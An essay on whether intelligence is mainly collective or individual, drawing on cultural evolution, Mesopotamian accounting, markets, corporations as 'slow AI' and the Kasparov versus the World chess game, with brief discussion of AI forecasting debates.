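Researchers who stress copying say that humans live in a *cultural niche*. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that people survive in so many environments because they inherit methods that no individual could work out, often without knowing why the methods work. In one of their examples, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows. The group went without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them. The Polar Inuit could not reinvent the tools themselves, even though they had normal human brains and badly needed them.

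Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, gives reasoning the central role. He argues that humans overcome the defences of plants and animals by working out cause and effect and planning accordingly. In his account, language lets them share what they learn easily and cooperation makes sharing worthwhile, so intelligence, language and social life evolved together, each making the others more useful. In an earlier book, quoted by Muthukrishna and Henrich, Pinker describes invention as what happens when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and makes something new.

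The two sides agree that a person alone achieves little, but they disagree about where improvements come from. Henrich holds that most are lucky errors and occasional experiments that others choose to copy, while Pinker holds that most come from someone thinking the problem through.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked participants to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its four spokes. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, and the next person saw the results of the last two. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later participants understood the physics no better than earlier ones. In a second version, participants also passed on their theories. This did not produce faster wheels, and an incomplete theory tended to narrow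 what the next person understood.

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. Even the original result shows only that a ratchet *can* work without understanding. The wheel had a handful of settings and gave a clear score within seconds, so trying settings and keeping the best worked well. That strategy would rarely produce a working steam engine. *Not by transmission alone* likewise criticizes research on cultural evolution for concentrating on how ideas spread and paying too little attention to how people invent them.

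The dispute over the two niches matters for AI. If progress comes mainly from selecting and copying ideas, adding more members of ordinary ability may be enough, but if it comes mainly from reasoning, better members produce better ideas for everyone to copy.

### Apes, toddlers and bees

Henrich begins his case for culture with how little raw brainpower seems to explain. Collins (2016) recounts in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success* that a trained chimpanzee can often beat people at recalling the order of digits that flash briefly on a screen. But people who practised the task as much as the chimpanzee have matched its scores.

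Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made a broader comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time. In social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children succeeded 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. Human experimenters ran the tests, which may have favoured the children, but the gap is large. The results suggest that young children are far better than chimpanzees at learning from others but not much better at reasoning about objects.

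That ability seems to need a human brain. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. She did as well as he did on many practical tasks but never learned to talk. Viki, a chimpanzee whom Keith and Catherine Hayes raised in the following decades, learned about four words after long training. Speech is an unfair test because apes have poor control over their voices, and the bonobo Kanzi later learned to communicate with symbols and to understand many spoken sentences. But no ape raised among people has acquired anything like the range of human culture. These apes had access to the same collective brain as human children, but their own brains limited how much they could learn from it.

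Culture also shapes what animals notice. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe an experiment in which wild chimpanzees found honey in holes drilled in a log. Chimpanzees from communities that already used dipping sticks made sticks and got the honey. Those from other communities failed, and some threw away a stick that the experimenters had left standing in the hole.

Two studies from 2024 narrowed the gap between humans and other animals by showing that bumblebees and chimpanzees can socially learn skills they fail to invent. Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a puzzle box that required two steps and rewarded only the second. No bee solved it unaided in up to 24 days. The experimenters trained some bees by temporarily rewarding the first step as well, and 5 of the 15 untrained bees that foraged with them learned the whole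 sequence. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees a peanut dispenser that worked only if they fetched a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball in. None solved it in three months. After the experimenters trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to use the dispenser.

So humans are not the only animals that can learn from others what they could not invent themselves. But people supplied the invention in both studies, and neither showed animals improving it. Humans remain distinctive because they keep improving what they learn from others.

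Brains also matter in the cultural account. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that human brains grew because culture offered more and more worth learning. In their simulations, this runaway growth was more likely to begin with ancestors who were already good at learning alone, since copying helps only when someone has knowledge worth copying. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, similarly reports that innovation, tool use and social learning in birds and primates are all associated with larger forebrain regions. Cumulative culture seems to have required an upgrade to individual hardware and probably caused further upgrades, though Evans and colleagues are right that it was more than that.

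### The ape-to-human step in AI forecasts

AI forecasters care about this history because it is the only known case of a species going from making simple tools to building spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) used it to estimate the return on "cognitive reinvestment", the extra ability a mind gains by using its ability to become smarter. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees', and natural selection, a slow and blind process, made the changes in a few million years. Yet humans can do enormously more. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements to a mind do not run into steeply diminishing returns around the human level, so a self-improving AI system might advance very fast.

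Quintin Pope (2023) interprets the same step differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The AI researcher Nate Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden jump in AI systems' abilities that their safety training doesn't keep up with. Pope starts from the fact that brains learn faster than evolution, because a brain adjusts itself throughout life while evolution adjusts genes once per generation. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, their abilities grew rapidly. In Pope's view, that gain was available only once. AI training changes the model directly and developers keep the result, so there is no comparable loss to eliminate.

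Pope accepts much of the claim that past gains were social, but he thinks the next ones need not be. Yudkowsky gives most of the credit for past gains to the hardware of individual brains.

Pope allows that AI progress could still accelerate in other ways, for example if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) replied that these exceptions are much of what people who expect a sharp left turn worry about. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, objected that humans did more than store what they knew. They also created new fields of knowledge from scratch with no change in their brains, and Byrnes argues that an AI system able to keep learning in this open-ended way could make a leap that present training methods do not produce. Both replies weaken Pope's conclusion that a jump is unlikely, but neither shows that the human jump came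 mainly from better brains.

Archaeological dates do not settle the matter either. According to *The acheulean handaxe*, toolmaking began to change much faster after stone handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. One explanation is that the brain gained a new capacity. A change about 100,000 years ago would fit the signs of modern behaviour that appear at African sites soon afterwards. But those signs vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later return, which would be odd if a genetic change had produced them. The dates are also a problem for explanations based on population growth, since Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that Africa's population was shrinking when this behaviour appeared.

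There is also a selection effect, because only a species that has taken this step can study it. That it happened once is therefore weak evidence of how easily it happens. The physicist Brandon Carter counted a final breakthrough in brain development among the possible "hard steps" of evolution, steps so improbable that they would never happen on most planets with life. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that no step was intrinsically improbable and that the timing depended on when the Earth became habitable for each new form of life. If Carter is right, small brain changes usually produce no such breakthrough, and Yudkowsky's favourable ratio of effort to result held in our lineage only by luck.

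The home-raised apes and the Polar Inuit together suggest that neither reading is complete. The apes gained little from human culture, and the Inuit, with human brains, could not quickly replace the culture they had lost. A small improvement in a brain that can learn from others helps more when there is more to learn, so the return Yudkowsky wants to measure depended on the culture available at the time. Today's AI systems start with an enormous amount of human writing, so better learning ability could help them at once. But they may already have gained much of the benefit of that writing, as Pope thinks.

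In Henrich's model, human populations had to be large to retain their skills, partly because each generation copied the last one badly. Developers, however, can copy a trained model exactly and go back to an earlier version if a change makes it worse, so even a single line of models need never lose a skill. A larger group could still find improvements faster by trying more variations, but it would no longer be needed to prevent the loss of skills, which is the role of population size in Henrich's explanation of Tasmania.

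## Writing, accounting and the early state

The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because the knowledge of how to build one existed only in people's heads. Writing stores some knowledge outside them. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts on clay. Thousands of similar tablets survive, so historians can check in some detail what the accounting system did and what people still had to do themselves.

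### From clay tokens to yearly accounts

The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traced writing in Mesopotamia, roughly modern Iraq, to small clay counters called tokens. In *Tokens and Writing*, she interprets cones, spheres and disks as measures of grain and a tetrahedron as a unit of labour. By about 3300 BC, cities such as Uruk had some 350 subtypes of token, including miniature garments and tools.

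Officials sealed sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls. On some balls they also pressed the tokens into the outer surface, leaving marks that matched the contents. These marks made the tokens unnecessary, and flat tablets with the same marks replaced the balls. Around 3300 BC, scribes at Uruk began to combine the numbers with a wider range of signs for goods, people and offices.

Later scholars accept only part of this history. Englund, in *Accounting in proto-cuneiform*, agrees that the simple tokens led to the number signs, because the marks on the balls match the numbers on early tablets. But he notes that critics fault Schmandt-Besserat for overstating how systematic the tokens were and how much their shapes meant. Bennison-Chapman's *Reconsidering ‘Tokens’* (2018) asks whether the earliest clay objects, from thousands of years before Uruk, were accounting devices or tools with many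 uses.

The first tablets were almost all administrative. They use an artificial year of twelve 30-day months and a standard grain measure that Englund thinks was one labourer's ration for a month, which would make a thirtieth of it a day's ration. In one school exercise, the pupil had to calculate the grain needed for 6,000 items that each took a thirtieth of a measure. The answer is 200 measures, enough to feed 200 labourers for a month. Units like these let officials plan bread, beer and labour together. Later scribes wrote thousands of lists of workers and their monthly grain. Sallaberger and Pruß (2015), in *Home and Work in Early Bronze Age Mesopotamia*, date these lists to a span of more than five centuries.

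Englund (2003), in *The Year*, reconstructs one account in full. It comes from the city of Umma in about 2036 BC and covers 33 workers under a foreman named Lu-Šara. The bookkeeper first added up the workdays that the foreman owed:

| Charged to Lu-Šara | Workdays |
|---|---|
| Arrears from the previous year | 456⅙ |
| 24 workers at half the full rate, for 12 months | 4,320 |
| 8 porters for 12 months and one for 4 months | 3,000 |
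| Days off reclaimed from a sick porter | 24 |
| A further charge, apparently a tax | 420 |
| **Total** | **8,220⅙** |

He then subtracted the work that Lu-Šara could prove. Whenever the crew finished a job, such as dredging a canal or moving reeds by barge, the official who received the work sealed a small tablet as a receipt. The bookkeeper sorted the receipts and converted them into workdays, so that 15 men working for two days became 30 workdays. By the end of the year Lu-Šara was more than 1,700 workdays short, nearly four times the arrears he had started with. The state treated the shortfall as a debt, and if a foreman died or fled, it could take his property, his slaves and members of his family.

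The bookkeeper could rely on the seals, so he didn't need to know the workers or watch them work. He didn't need to remember the previous year either, because clerks filed old tablets in labelled baskets. One surviving label covers 13 years of livestock records. Writing therefore let people track obligations among strangers for longer than anyone could reliably remember them.

### Did writing change minds?

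The British anthropologist Jack Goody argued that writing also changes how people think. Speech vanishes once spoken, but a reader can reread a text, compare two statements and notice that they conflict. Writers of lists and tables have to decide which heading each item belongs under, a kind of sorting that conversation rarely requires. Goody's *The Logic of Writing and the Organization of Society* (1986), which Evans and colleagues cite, extends the argument to institutions such as the state. Goody said that the effects of literacy depend on the culture that uses it, though critics often describe him as a technological determinist.

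The tablets from Uruk fit part of this argument. According to Englund, word lists make up less than 1% of the earliest tablets but close to 20% of those from the next phase. So scribes began to classify words on a large scale only after they had been keeping accounts for some time. This was a new use for writing, but it isn't evidence that the scribes reasoned better than other people.

Testing how literacy affects reasoning is difficult because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn much else. To get around this problem, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script in which each sign stands for a syllable. The Vai usually learn it from a friend or relative and use it for letters and personal records. Some also learn to read Arabic to study the Qur'an, and some learn English at school. Scribner and Cole could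 therefore compare people who had learned to read in different ways with people who could not read.

Scribner and Cole, in *Literacy without Schooling*, questioned the belief, common among developmental psychologists, that reading and writing inevitably transform the mind. Their book *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reports part of their fieldwork from 1973 to 1978. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, explains that they had in mind the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's earlier study of Uzbek villagers.

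People who could read only the Vai script showed no general improvement in abstract thinking, memory or logic. Schooling did make a difference, especially to how well people explained their answers. Literacy outside school had narrow effects that matched what people used it for. Readers of the Vai script, who wrote letters, were better at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it. The script has no spaces between words, and its readers were also better at piecing together sentences from separately spoken syllables. Students of the Qur'an, who memorised verses by adding a little at a time, were better at recalling lists that grew in the same way.

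The Vai case is strong evidence against the idea that learning a script is enough to make someone a better reasoner. It is weaker evidence against Goody's claim about societies, because the Vai used their script mainly for private purposes, such as family letters, and had no large body of scholarship in it that would let readers build on centuries of argument.

Sumerian scribes spent years in school. They probably became skilled at arithmetic and classification through training and practice, with no change in their innate mental capacity. Most of the people whose work they recorded gained no such skills. Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) note in *Writing and the State* that few people in early Mesopotamia could read and even fewer could write.

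### Writing and the growth of states

States existed before writing, so writing can't have been necessary to create them. It may still have helped them grow, or growing states may have needed more records. Benati and colleagues looked for the effects of writing in 32 Mesopotamian polities (independent political units) between 3500 and 2900 BC. They found that polities that adopted writing put up more and larger government buildings and were more likely to have several levels of officials, but found no sign that writing increased military power.

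The cause could also run the other way, since rulers chose whether to adopt writing and those with a capable administration may have had more use for it. Size mattered at the start, because Uruk was by far the largest polity when writing appeared there. Writing then spread to places governed by religious elites, whose temples employed many unrelated people. Neither a polity's size nor its distance from Uruk explains this later spread.

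In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tried to work out the order of events worldwide. They placed societies on a family tree of languages and estimated how often writing and statehood each arose with and without the other. Societies with writing became states at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for societies without it. States adopted writing at a rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for other societies. Each therefore seems to have made the other more likely.

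They also estimated that societies adopted writing only after they began to levy taxes. That result is less secure, because they had tax data for only 83 societies, and 5 of the 53 that levied no taxes had writing. Their model also treats traits as inherited from ancestral societies, but many societies borrowed their scripts from neighbours.

The largest comparison uses Seshat, a database of past societies. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) collected 51 variables on 414 societies from 30 regions, spanning 10,000 years. They combined the variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money, and used principal component analysis to find the combination of measures along which the societies differed most. This combination accounted for 77% of the variation, so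 a society that scored high on one measure usually scored high on the rest.

A strong correlation does not show which change came first. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, therefore turned to the second component, which accounts for only 6% of the variation. A society scores high on it if its writing, texts and money are advanced for its size, and low if it is large but keeps simple records. As overall complexity rises, the average score on this component falls, then rises, then falls again.

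Shin and colleagues infer that societies first grow mainly in size until they reach a *scale threshold*, after which improvements in writing, record-keeping and money become more important. They also infer that once these improvements pass an *information threshold*, further growth in size becomes easier.

The pattern is plausible, but there are several reasons for caution:

- About 3,700 of the 21,000 values in the 2018 dataset were missing, and Turchin and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They acknowledge that many of the other values rest on subjective judgements.
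- The 414 cases are not 414 separate societies. Shin and colleagues count 285 distinct polities, some of which appear in more than one century.
- The societies fall into two clusters, one of low and one of high complexity, which might suggest two natural types of society. Shin and colleagues conclude that the clustering is probably a statistical artefact, partly because the records for different regions begin at different stages of development.
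- They identified the thresholds largely by inspecting graphs, and their sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs.

The histories of individual regions are also less clear than the averages. Italy had writing and coins before Rome's great expansion, which fits the second half of the theory. In Japan's Kansai region, the leading clan enlarged its territory during the fifth and sixth centuries while also developing a bureaucracy and adopting a script modelled on Chinese. Data at hundred-year intervals can hardly show whether territorial growth drove the changes in administration and writing or the reverse.

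The Inca empire, the most revealing exception, governed millions of people without conventional writing. It kept its records on *khipus* (also spelled quipus), sets of knotted cords. Knots at different heights on a cord stood for units, tens, hundreds and so on. To record 234, a khipu keeper tied two knots in the hundreds position, three in the tens and a long knot with four turns in the units. Some cords recorded the totals of other cords, much like the last line of a Mesopotamian account.

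In the Seshat sample, the Inca region of Cuzco is the only part of the Americas to pass the information threshold, but in 1500 it scored −2.26 on the second component. The score is low partly because the database measures writing, texts and money, so it can undervalue a society that stored its information on strings. The Inca case suggests that a large state needs a dependable way to keep records, but not necessarily a script.

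### Was the system more intelligent than the scribe?

Evans and colleagues are clearly right in one respect. The accounting office at Umma could combine reports from many officials and carry a balance from year to year, which no scribe could have done from memory. The office also did better on a stricter comparison, with the same number of scribes working separately. If each had used their own units and kept their own tablets, they could not have produced Lu-Šara's account, however good they were at arithmetic.

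Evans and colleagues offer no evidence that the scribe failed to understand the system, though. Lu-Šara's own seal describes him as a scribe, so he could probably read the record of his debt. The 420 workdays of tax in his account were for the *bala*, which *Institutional Lending Practices in the Ur III Period (ca. 2110–2003 BC)* (Notizia 2022) describes as a rotating tax that supplied state projects with goods and labour from the provinces. An ordinary clerk may not have known how the whole scheme worked, but officials planned the accounting system, so it is a poor example of improvement without understanding.

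"More intelligent" is also misleading, because the system was good at only one kind of task. The account showed that Lu-Šara's crew had fallen further behind, but not why. The men might have been idle, a canal might have silted up, or the quota might have been impossible to meet. Someone had to visit the fields, ask questions and think of an explanation, because applying the bookkeeping rules could not reveal the cause. *An Interdisciplinary Overview of a Mesopotamian City and its Hinterlands* observes that the Umma archive contains almost nothing about ordinary people's lives beyond the work they owed and delivered, so the records would not have helped much with the workers' side either.

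Evans and colleagues could reply that the system included its officials, who could deal with unfamiliar problems. That is true, but it makes the comparison trivial, because a group that includes the scribe can do anything he can. A more informative finding would be that the officials together solved new problems that none of them could have solved alone, but the accounts don't show this.

Written records eventually helped people solve harder problems. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, whom Benati and colleagues quote, argued that writing allowed clerks to develop arithmetic, geometry and astronomy. Babylonian astronomers later kept dated observations for centuries and used them to predict eclipses, which recur in a cycle of about 18 years. An observer relying on memory would have struggled to find that cycle and would not have lived long enough to check it many times. The astronomers still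 had to recognise the pattern, but the archive gave them far more observations than any one of them could have made.

The history of writing and accounting supports the case for collective intelligence, because people achieved more with the same brains. But some of the benefit came from the written records themselves, which also help someone who works alone. A single AI system that could store its results and consult them later would gain that part of the benefit without belonging to a society.

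## Markets, firms and scientific communities

Unlike the accounts that officials designed at Umma, the price system that coordinates a market had no designer. Few of its users could explain it, and it draws on far more knowledge than any one of them has. Firms and scientific communities also combine what their members know, though with more planning. These institutions still exist, so researchers can test how much a group adds to what its members can do alone and how quickly that gain shrinks as the group grows.

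### How institutions use scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind holds all the facts an economy needs. A panel of experts could collect the scientific knowledge, but much of the rest is what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge can use it only if they make the decision themselves or are consulted. Statistics convey it badly, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality.

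Hayek used tin to show how prices coordinate people. If a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. The substitutes become more expensive too, and their users adjust in turn. Most of these people never learn why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to. Without a common price, the manufacturers would know their own needs but not how urgently others wanted the metal. The market therefore passes the strict test of outperforming the same people working separately.

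Hayek concedes that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result as a market, though even that mind would need something like prices to avoid recalculating everything after each small change. His case for markets rests on the difficulty of gathering the information in time. An AI system that could read every invoice and sensor would find this easier, but it would still miss whatever people know and never record.

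Managers and routines coordinate much of the work inside a firm, as prices do outside it. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that a person can weigh only a few facts and options at once. An organisation gets round this limit by splitting a large decision into small ones and giving each employee the goals and information for one of them. For example, a buyer needs the specification and budget for an alloy but not the engineers' reasons for choosing it.

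Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates the value of splitting work with a parable about two watchmakers. Their watches have 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a customer interrupts. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Hora completes a ten-part unit in about 90% of attempts (0.99¹⁰), while Tempus completes a watch about 43 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora's method works only if the watch can be built from stable units, and a firm likewise needs problems that can be divided. Bostrom's indivisible problems cannot be split into such units.

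For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins observed the navigators of a US Navy ship, who worked as a team to fix its position every few minutes when it was near land. Two sailors took bearings on landmarks, a third recorded them, and a fourth drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. Once, as the ship entered harbour, its gyrocompass failed, and the crew had to calculate each true bearing by adding the bearing relative to the ship, the ship's magnetic heading and two corrections. At first they added the numbers in varying orders and made mistakes. Over the next few dozen bearings they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the arithmetic, largely without planning it.

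This is close to what the social claim predicts, since much of the improvement came from how the work was arranged. But one sailor could do the whole job on the open sea, where there is more time between position fixes. The team solved the same kind of problem as a lone navigator, but fast enough for a harbour.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some writers think that people built superhuman intelligences long ago. In a talk published by Edge, the computer scientist Danny Hillis gives corporations and nation states as examples. He considers them much more powerful than people in some respects and much weaker in others, with goals that may not match those of their creators, owners or customers. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), he calls governments and corporations "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that people designed to serve them. The science-fiction writer Charles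 Stross calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to predict how AI will behave. A reader in the discussion thread *Dude you broke the future* (2018) doubts the comparison, because corporations operate among other institutions and can to some degree examine themselves and adapt. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong extends the label "slow AI" to markets, bureaucracies and democracies.

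In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) says the *singularity* has already happened. The term usually means a future point at which technology changes too fast for people to foresee what follows. Shalizi identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it "was over by the close of 1918". He lists the usual signs, including unpredictable exponential growth in technology and a disorienting transformation of human life, and says each has already occurred. The longer extract in The New Atlantis adds the creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing". Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) explains that these systems are the self-regulating market and bureaucracy, which have no human-like purpose but a relentless tendency to expand.

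Shalizi later developed the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell. Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes their description of markets and bureaucracies as systems that turn the chaos of collective knowledge into "useful simplifications". Prices and lines in a government's accounts are examples. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* repeats the claim that the singularity began two centuries ago and adds that it has been messier than anyone could have known. This work is directly linked to the social claim, because Evans and colleagues cite an article that Evans wrote with Farrell, Shalizi and the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

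Shalizi makes a good case that new institutions can accompany changes as large as those people expect from superhuman AI. But that doesn't make the institutions superintelligent, since coal and steam, which replaced muscle rather than thought, also drove the industrial revolution.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander rejected the label in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015), arguing that many ordinary minds do not add up to one of higher quality. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* illustrates the argument with the claim that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

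The example is plausible but untested, and Einstein had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry that the theory needed. A reader's comment on the AISafety.info article raises a deeper objection: people could in principle organise themselves to imitate a greater mind. With enough clerks and enough time, they could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including a superintelligent one. This shows that groups have no absolute limit on quality, but it gives the social claim only limited support, because someone would first have to write the program.

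Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as *efficient* relative to an observer if the observer can neither predict its mistakes nor think of a better strategy for its goals. Short-term share prices come close to meeting the first condition, since nobody can reliably predict 10% monthly moves in the shares of large companies. Individual companies are not efficient. When a company sacks its chief executive, its share price often jumps, because many outsiders had known for years that the company was making a mistake. Markets are efficient only as estimators, and nobody has found a way to make a stock market design a nuclear power plant.

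A commenter on the Arbital article objects that its test is too strict, because a system can be valuable or dangerous long before it is smarter than people in every way. That is true, and it is a good reason to study how societies control corporations. But Arbital's test is the relevant one for deciding whether human groups have already reached general superintelligence, and they clearly have not.

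In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Alexander answers the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that fears of AI are really fears of capitalism. Alexander agrees that a corporation and a superintelligent machine might both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value, but he denies that this resemblance is evidence about whether the machine is possible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he points out, and nobody concludes from this that they will never exist. The same objection applies to Evans and colleagues wherever they treat corporations and states as a preview of what AI will become.

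### How much do more minds add?

In *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles says that SpaceX can design a better rocket than any one engineer could, because specialists in engines, structures and electronics each work on what they do best. He calls this broad intelligence rather than high intelligence, since the firm is no better at each speciality than its best specialist.

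Inventing a strategy is harder to divide. A team can still ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one, and Miles built a toy model of this. Each person's ideas vary in quality around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent and the team always recognises the best, its expected quality is as follows:

| People | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
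| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | about 228 |

Miles reports smaller gains, to about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. With either figure, going from one person to a hundred helps a lot, and the next nine hundred add much less. Real teams gain less than the table suggests, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas.

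The model covers only one round, but science has many. If two people start each round from the better of their last two ideas, they gain about 11 points a round and overtake the thousand people's single attempt after six rounds. This is the cultural ratchet again, and it depends on improvements staying as easy to find as they were at the start. One person working alone could get just as far in twice the time by making two attempts per round and keeping the better one.

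Miles argues that a group is also limited by its ability to recognise a good idea. In a 2016 game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a commentator took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, but it turned out to be more or less the move that won the game. A committee of Go players would almost certainly have rejected it. This limit matters less where a cheap test can replace judgement. A drug company needn't know in advance which compound works if it can try a thousand of them on cells in a dish. Rockets are expensive to test, and judging a blueprint takes much the same skill as drawing one.

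Miles distinguishes *throughput*, how much work a system completes in a given time, from *latency*, how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. A large firm has superhuman throughput, but its latency can't be lower than that of its slowest necessary member, and meetings usually increase it. He thinks this slowness, which an organisation of fast AI agents would not share, is a large part of why governments can control corporations.

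### Kasparov against the World

Miles cites a 1999 chess game as evidence that teams do not combine their intelligence well, while the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, cites it as evidence that they can. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against the World, a team open to anyone who wanted to vote on its moves. Each side had a day per move, and the World played the move with the most votes. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, though Microsoft, the host, counted more than 58,000. The World resigned after 62 moves.

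Kasparov said he put more effort into this game than any other and often could not tell who was winning. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World team that, in Nielsen's view, coordinated far less well. Comparing the two games is the nearest thing to a strict test here, because the teams differed mainly in how they organised themselves. But there was only one game of each kind, and the opponents were different.

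Most of the coordination came from Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of four young players whom Microsoft had appointed to advise the voters. Krush and Regan (1999) recall in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that using junior players was apparently Kasparov's idea. Krush was the only one of the four who spent much time on the public forum. She collected the best suggestions and consulted grandmasters. She also published a tree of possible moves and replies, with the arguments for and against each line, so nobody had to re-examine a line that someone else had already refuted. Richard Bean, who described the match for the technology site Slashdot that October, also says she put in far more effort than the other three.

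On move 10 she proposed a move nobody had played before in that position, and Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess". The World followed her recommendation every time from then until move 50. Kasparov gained a decisive advantage only after move 51.

One reader who discussed the game with Nielsen thought the crowd was irrelevant. A position typically offers about 30 legal moves. If half the voters choose at random, they give each move less than 2% of the total vote, and if the other half divide evenly between two expert suggestions, they give each suggestion 25%. The vote filters out bad moves, including the illegal ones that once attracted 2.4% of votes, but it adds nothing to what the experts proposed. Another reader, who had voted in the match, recalled that by move 18 he had stopped reading the other advisers because everyone knew whose recommendation would win the vote.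 Kasparov thought he was playing against Krush's management team.

Krush disagreed and said that she had relied on ideas from many people. Nielsen agrees with her and argues that she made better choices than stronger players because she knew more of what everyone else had found. On this reading, the unit of cognition was Krush, her correspondents and the most active forum members, far fewer than 50,000 people, together with the analysis tree.

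The slow pace also made the individual players better. One of Nielsen's readers, a strong amateur, says he struggles by email against some opponents he could beat blindfolded in person, because by email they can look up openings and move the pieces around while thinking. He would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at one move a day. Neither side in the match was a lone human mind, since both used chess programs and Kasparov had advisers.

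*Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* reports that in November 1999 Peter Karrer completed an exhaustive computer analysis of one endgame that could have arisen in the game. The analysis confirmed much of the human analysts' shared work, but it also found two wins for White that all of them had missed.

The game shows that a well-organised group can perform much better than its typical member and nearly as well as the best individual in the world. It provides no evidence that a group can surpass that individual at a task that cannot be divided, and one lost game is not enough to support Nielsen's claim that the World solved problems "well beyond the reach of any of them alone".

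### Measuring the intelligence of small groups

Laboratory studies have more groups and better controls. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists experiments going back to the 1920s, and groups did better than individuals in most of them. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved logic puzzles far more often than people working alone. One advantage was error correction, since the person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Larger groups didn't always do better than smaller ones, and in a 1952 experiment on games of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

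However, comparing a group with one person is too easy a test. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon made this point about the 1932 results in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955).

In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) asked people to crack a code in which ten letters stood for ten digits. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than even the best of an equal number of people working alone, so interaction helped on this task. Pairs did worse than the larger groups, but adding a fourth or fifth member brought no further gain.

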